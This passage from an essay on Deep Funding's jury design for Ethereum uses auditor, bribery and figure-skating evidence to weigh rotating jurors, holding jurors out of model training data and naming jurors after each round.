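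The three-year limit was a form of rotation, but it did not prevent false reports. The factory also chose the next auditor, so a reputation for leniency brought in work. Factories paid about $480 for an audit on average, although proper sampling and testing at a typical textile factory would have cost about $800. Many auditors probably did not take all the samples.

The experiment ran in 2009 and 2010 and covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. For about half of them, chosen at random, the researchers assigned the auditor at random and paid a flat fee of about $900 from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning. In the second year, pay depended on how close the auditors' readings came to the engineers'. The most accurate half of auditors got $1,050 per audit, and the least accurate quarter got $700.

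Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of factories were within the limit for airborne particles, but 59% of the engineers' readings were over it. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut that to about 5%.

About six months after the last audits, pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new rules than at those under the old rules. The reduction came from the dirtiest factories, which faced the greatest risk of closure because the regulator rarely shut down a factory that was only slightly over the limit. A few extremely dirty factories under the old rules account for part of the gap, and capping the highest 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11 standard deviations.

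In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when the researchers assigned it to a factory than when the factory hired it. The reform therefore changed how firms reported and did not work only by attracting honest auditors.

But the researchers introduced the changes as a package, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from random assignment. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. The changes also depended on one another. Higher pay without re-checks would have given auditors more money for the same false reports, and re-checks would have had less effect if factories could still reward a lenient auditor with more work. The results cover only two years, and the engineers might have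 begun colluding with the auditors later.

### A second opinion is not a second measurement

A large gap between two teams' readings of the same chimney suggests that one team got it wrong, but two jurors who disagree about Prysm may both be sincere and competent. If Deep Funding paid jurors for agreeing with a re-check, they would earn the most by guessing what most jurors would say. Nalla-1's recommendation, which every Verdict juror sees, would be an obvious guess.

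A re-check would be more useful if it came from outside the usual pool of jurors, just as the re-checks in Gujarat came from college engineers who never audited these factories themselves. For example, cryptographers who don't work on Ethereum could compare two cryptography libraries without seeing the AI's opinion. If Ethereum developers consistently favoured famous projects more than the outsiders did, the gap would be evidence of a shared bias, though it could also arise because the outsiders know less about what Ethereum needs.

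Repeating 20% of GG24's planned 200 top-level comparisons would mean 40 re-checks. If jurors picked the more famous project in 70% of those pairs and outsiders picked it in 50%, the difference would be about 1.9 times its standard error, just short of the usual threshold for ruling out chance. The organisers would probably need more than 40 re-checks to detect a smaller difference.

### Bribing a stranger

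Abbink's *Staff Rotation* (1999) tested rotation in the laboratory, without the other changes. The German government was planning to rotate officials in sensitive posts, and Abbink wanted to know whether this would reduce bribery.

His game had 30 rounds. In each round, a player acting as a firm could offer up to 9 talers (the experiment's currency) to a player acting as an official. If the official accepted, he or she received three times the offer, and both players faced a 0.3% chance of losing all their earnings and dropping out. The official then chose between two decisions. The honest one paid each player 36 talers. The manipulated one paid the firm 56 and the official 30, and cost each of the 16 other people in the session 3 talers.

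If the firm pays a bribe of 6 talers, plus the game's fee of 2 for making an offer, and the official manipulates the decision, each ends up with 48 talers, 12 more than they would have earned honestly. But if the official takes the bribe and then decides honestly, the official gets 54 and the firm is left with 28. The official therefore gains by cheating the firm in a single meeting, but may earn more by keeping the bargain if the two will meet again.

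When the same pairs played all 30 rounds, firms offered 2.93 talers on average and officials manipulated 43.3% of decisions. When a computer re-matched the players every round, the average offer fell to 1.65 talers and the share of manipulated decisions fell to 14.3%. Re-matched officials who were offered a bribe were also less likely to do what the firm wanted than those in fixed pairs. Abbink did not assign people to the two versions at random, because the fixed pairs came from an earlier experiment with the same game, but he used the same software and nearly identical instructions.

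Later experiments mostly found that rotation reduces corruption among officials, but its effect on the people offering bribes is less clear. *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany* (Bühren, 2020) found that when officials dealt with strangers, those in both countries returned favours less often, and German firms offered fewer and smaller bribes. *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle* (Fisar, Krčál and colleagues, 2020) studied officials who had committed themselves to returning favours. Rotation reduced the share of bribes they accepted and the number of bad decisions, but just as many firms offered bribes. If Deep Funding rotated its jurors, applicants might still send them as many messages as before, even if the messages had less effect.

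Most of Abbink's players were students in Bonn, who earned about 36 marks for an hour and a half. They sat behind curtains and didn't know who their partners were, and the instructions never mentioned bribery. The players also didn't know that each firm kept meeting the same three officials.

A juror who leaves the Deep Funding jury is still a colleague, friend or possible employer of other Ethereum developers, and can return the favour somewhere else. Rotation also does nothing about a juror who favours a friend expecting nothing back. On the other hand, jurors have professional reputations to protect and may care more about the result than the students in the experiment cared about talers. The experiment is good evidence that corrupt deals are easier between people who expect to meet again, but I wouldn't expect rotation to cut favouritism in Deep Funding by two-thirds.

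### Figure skating hides its judges

The International Skating Union tried a different way of breaking up deals between figure skating judges. After vote-trading scandals at the 1998 and 2002 Winter Olympics, it hid which judge had given which mark and had a computer choose at random which judges' marks would count. Zitzewitz (2014), in *Does Transparency Reduce Favoritism and Corruption?*, explains that the union wanted to disrupt collusion. Judges who had promised to help another country's skater could no longer prove that they had done so, which gave the other side less reason to return the favour.

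According to Science News' *Figure skating judges get a 10 for duplicity*, Zitzewitz compared 16 competitions before the reform with 23 in the two years after it, and concluded that secrecy had increased favouritism towards judges' own countries. The union changed several other rules at the same time, so the comparison can't prove that secrecy was the cause, but it doesn't support the idea that hiding the marks would reduce favouritism.

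Keeping each judge's marks secret lets an honest judge refuse a national federation's request for a favour without the federation knowing, but it also stops journalists and statisticians from comparing a biased judge's marks with the rest of the panel's. Which effect matters more depends partly on who picks the judges, since a federation that has sent a loyal judge has little need to see the marks. Zitzewitz says in Dartmouth's *Ski Jumping Gets Olympic Judging Right* (2014) that national federations choose figure skating's judges and tend to pick the most biased ones, while ski jumping's international federation picks the least biased.

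Counting only some marks at random doesn't remove bias either. Suppose a computer draws nine of 12 judges and averages their marks. A biased judge has a 75% chance of supplying one-ninth of the score, which makes the judge's average share one-twelfth. That is the same share as if all 12 marks had counted, but the draw makes the result less predictable.

The union's members eventually voted to abolish anonymous judging, as IFS Magazine's *Jan Dijkema* reports.

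In Deep Funding, how jurors are chosen may matter as much as their anonymity. *Lessons from Building Verdict* proposes that every funded project supply an evaluator. This resembles figure skating's system, because each project would send someone with a reason to favour it. Central selection by the organisers is closer to ski jumping's system, but it tends to produce a jury of people the organisers already know.

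### Rotating a jury of 20

Deep Funding could rotate jurors between rounds and assign projects to them at random within a round. Verdict already does some random assignment. Jurors need to be able to skip projects they don't understand, but the organisers could leave each juror's three favourites out of the payment calculation, so that nobody could choose to judge a friend's project.

Rotating jurors between rounds would also make it less useful to study them individually or build AI personas of them. Each new jury would have a new δ, the chosen jurors' departure from their group's average bias, but rotation would not change that average, β. If Ethereum developers overrate famous projects, replacements drawn from the same group will too, and they will see the same advice from Nalla-1.

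A new δ also changes the payments, even when the projects haven't changed. Suppose a project received $10,000 in the last round, 20 jurors judge it each round, and a juror's estimate typically differs from the group's average by a factor of three. The table shows how much a change of jurors alone would typically move the payment.

| Jurors replaced each round | Typical low or high payment next round | People needed for four rounds |
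|---|---|---|
| All 20 | $7,100 or $14,200 | 80 |
| 10 | $7,800 or $12,800 | 50 |
| 5 | $8,400 or $11,900 | 35 |
| None | $10,000 | 20 |

The steady payment in the last row isn't necessarily fair. A fixed jury of 20 would typically differ from the group's average by a factor of about 1.28, and would repeat the same error every round. With an entirely new jury in each of four rounds, the errors would partly cancel, and the average over the four rounds would typically be off by a factor of about 1.13. Rotation therefore makes each payment less predictable but the total over several rounds more accurate, at least as a measure of what Ethereum developers think.

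Replacing five jurors a round looks feasible, but replacing all of them does not, because the organisers don't have 80 jurors. Only about 20 people finished Verdict's process, and the trial took roughly nine months to get comparisons from about 45.

New jurors also need help. Maintainers had to talk through their reasoning and learn the app before they gave good answers about dependencies, and often only one or two people know a project well enough to judge its dependencies. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, and the same reasoning applies to jurors. Rotation therefore suits the top-level comparisons much better than the dependency tables.

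### Keeping whole jurors out of the training data

The organisers can get one benefit of rotation without recruiting anyone, by withholding all of some jurors' answers and testing entrants on those. The 2025 contest tested entrants on new answers from jurors whose earlier answers they had already seen.

The difference matters most when one juror gives extreme answers. Suppose ten jurors judge similar pairs of projects. Nine say that one project is worth twice as much as the other, and the tenth says 500 times. If all ten appear in both the training and the hidden data, the ratio with the lowest squared error is about 3.5, and entrants gain by moving their predictions towards the extreme juror's answer.

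Now suppose the organisers put every comparison from six jurors, including the extreme one, in the training data and keep the other four jurors hidden. A direct fit to the training data gives a ratio of about 5. The hidden jurors all say 2, so the fit has an error of about 0.85 on each hidden comparison, while an entrant who ignored the extreme juror has no error. This split gives entrants a reason to consider which opinions other experts would share.

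However, the result depends on the draw, because the extreme juror has a 40% chance of ending up in the hidden group. The organisers can reduce this risk by dividing the jurors into, say, five groups and testing each model five times. Each time, the model trains on four groups and predicts the fifth group's answers, so every juror's answers count towards the final score exactly once.

For this to work, entrants would have to submit programs that the organisers can rerun, not just files of weights. This would have the advantage of ruling out files adjusted by hand to suit a leaderboard. Models that don't learn from jurors' answers, such as Gasquez's panel of nine language models, would need to run only once.

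Averaging each juror's errors before averaging across jurors would also help, because the busiest jurors would no longer count for more than the rest. The scoring rule would still need to limit outliers, because weighting jurors equally doesn't make an answer of 500 any less extreme.

In *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding*, Gasquez doesn't give separate results for his tests on random comparisons and on held-out jurors. The difference would be useful to know, because a model that does well on random comparisons but badly on new jurors has probably learned the habits of particular jurors.

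Splitting Verdict's 20 jurors into five groups would put only four people in each, so the scores would still be noisy. The hidden jurors would also share the biases of the visible ones. At the dependency level, a project's maintainer is often its only juror, so hiding that juror means hiding the whole project.

### Naming jurors after the round

Deep Funding's published comparisons identify jurors only by labels such as L1Juror8, so outsiders can't tell whether a juror works on a project they praised. Science News reports that Zitzewitz recommended publishing every figure skating judge's scores in an accessible database so that independent researchers could look for bias. Deep Funding could similarly publish jurors' names with their comparisons after each round, when it would be too late to lobby them about that round's payments.

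Researchers could then match the names to public code histories and test whether jurors favour projects they have contributed to. If comparisons were as noisy as in duemelin's fit to the 2025 data, the test would detect only strong favouritism. Suppose 20 jurors each make one comparison involving a project of their own. If they inflate its value fivefold on average, the effect would be about 3.5 times its standard error and unlikely to be due to chance, but researchers could easily miss a doubling, which would be only 1.5 times its standard error.

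The evidence against any one juror would be much weaker. If a juror inflated a project fivefold in three comparisons, the effect would be only 1.4 times its standard error. Publishing names could therefore lead people to accuse an honest juror over a few odd answers.

Publication has other drawbacks. A juror who has sold a vote could use the published answers to prove they delivered it, which figure skating's union wanted to prevent. Jurors might avoid giving low ratings to people they work with. Some would refuse to take part, and losing more than a few would weaken a jury of 20. If the same jurors returned, applicants would know whom to approach and entrants would know whose habits to study, so it would be safer to name jurors only when they leave the jury.

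As a cheaper compromise, the organisers could give an independent reviewer the jurors' names and all their answers, and publish only the reviewer's findings. John Emerson, a statistician at Yale, suggested an external review board for figure skating. The organisers could also publish each juror's declared conflicts next to their anonymous answers, and give returning jurors new labels every round so that entrants couldn't easily track them. Anonymity offers little protection for dependency tables, because anyone can guess that Prysm's table came from someone who works on Prysm.
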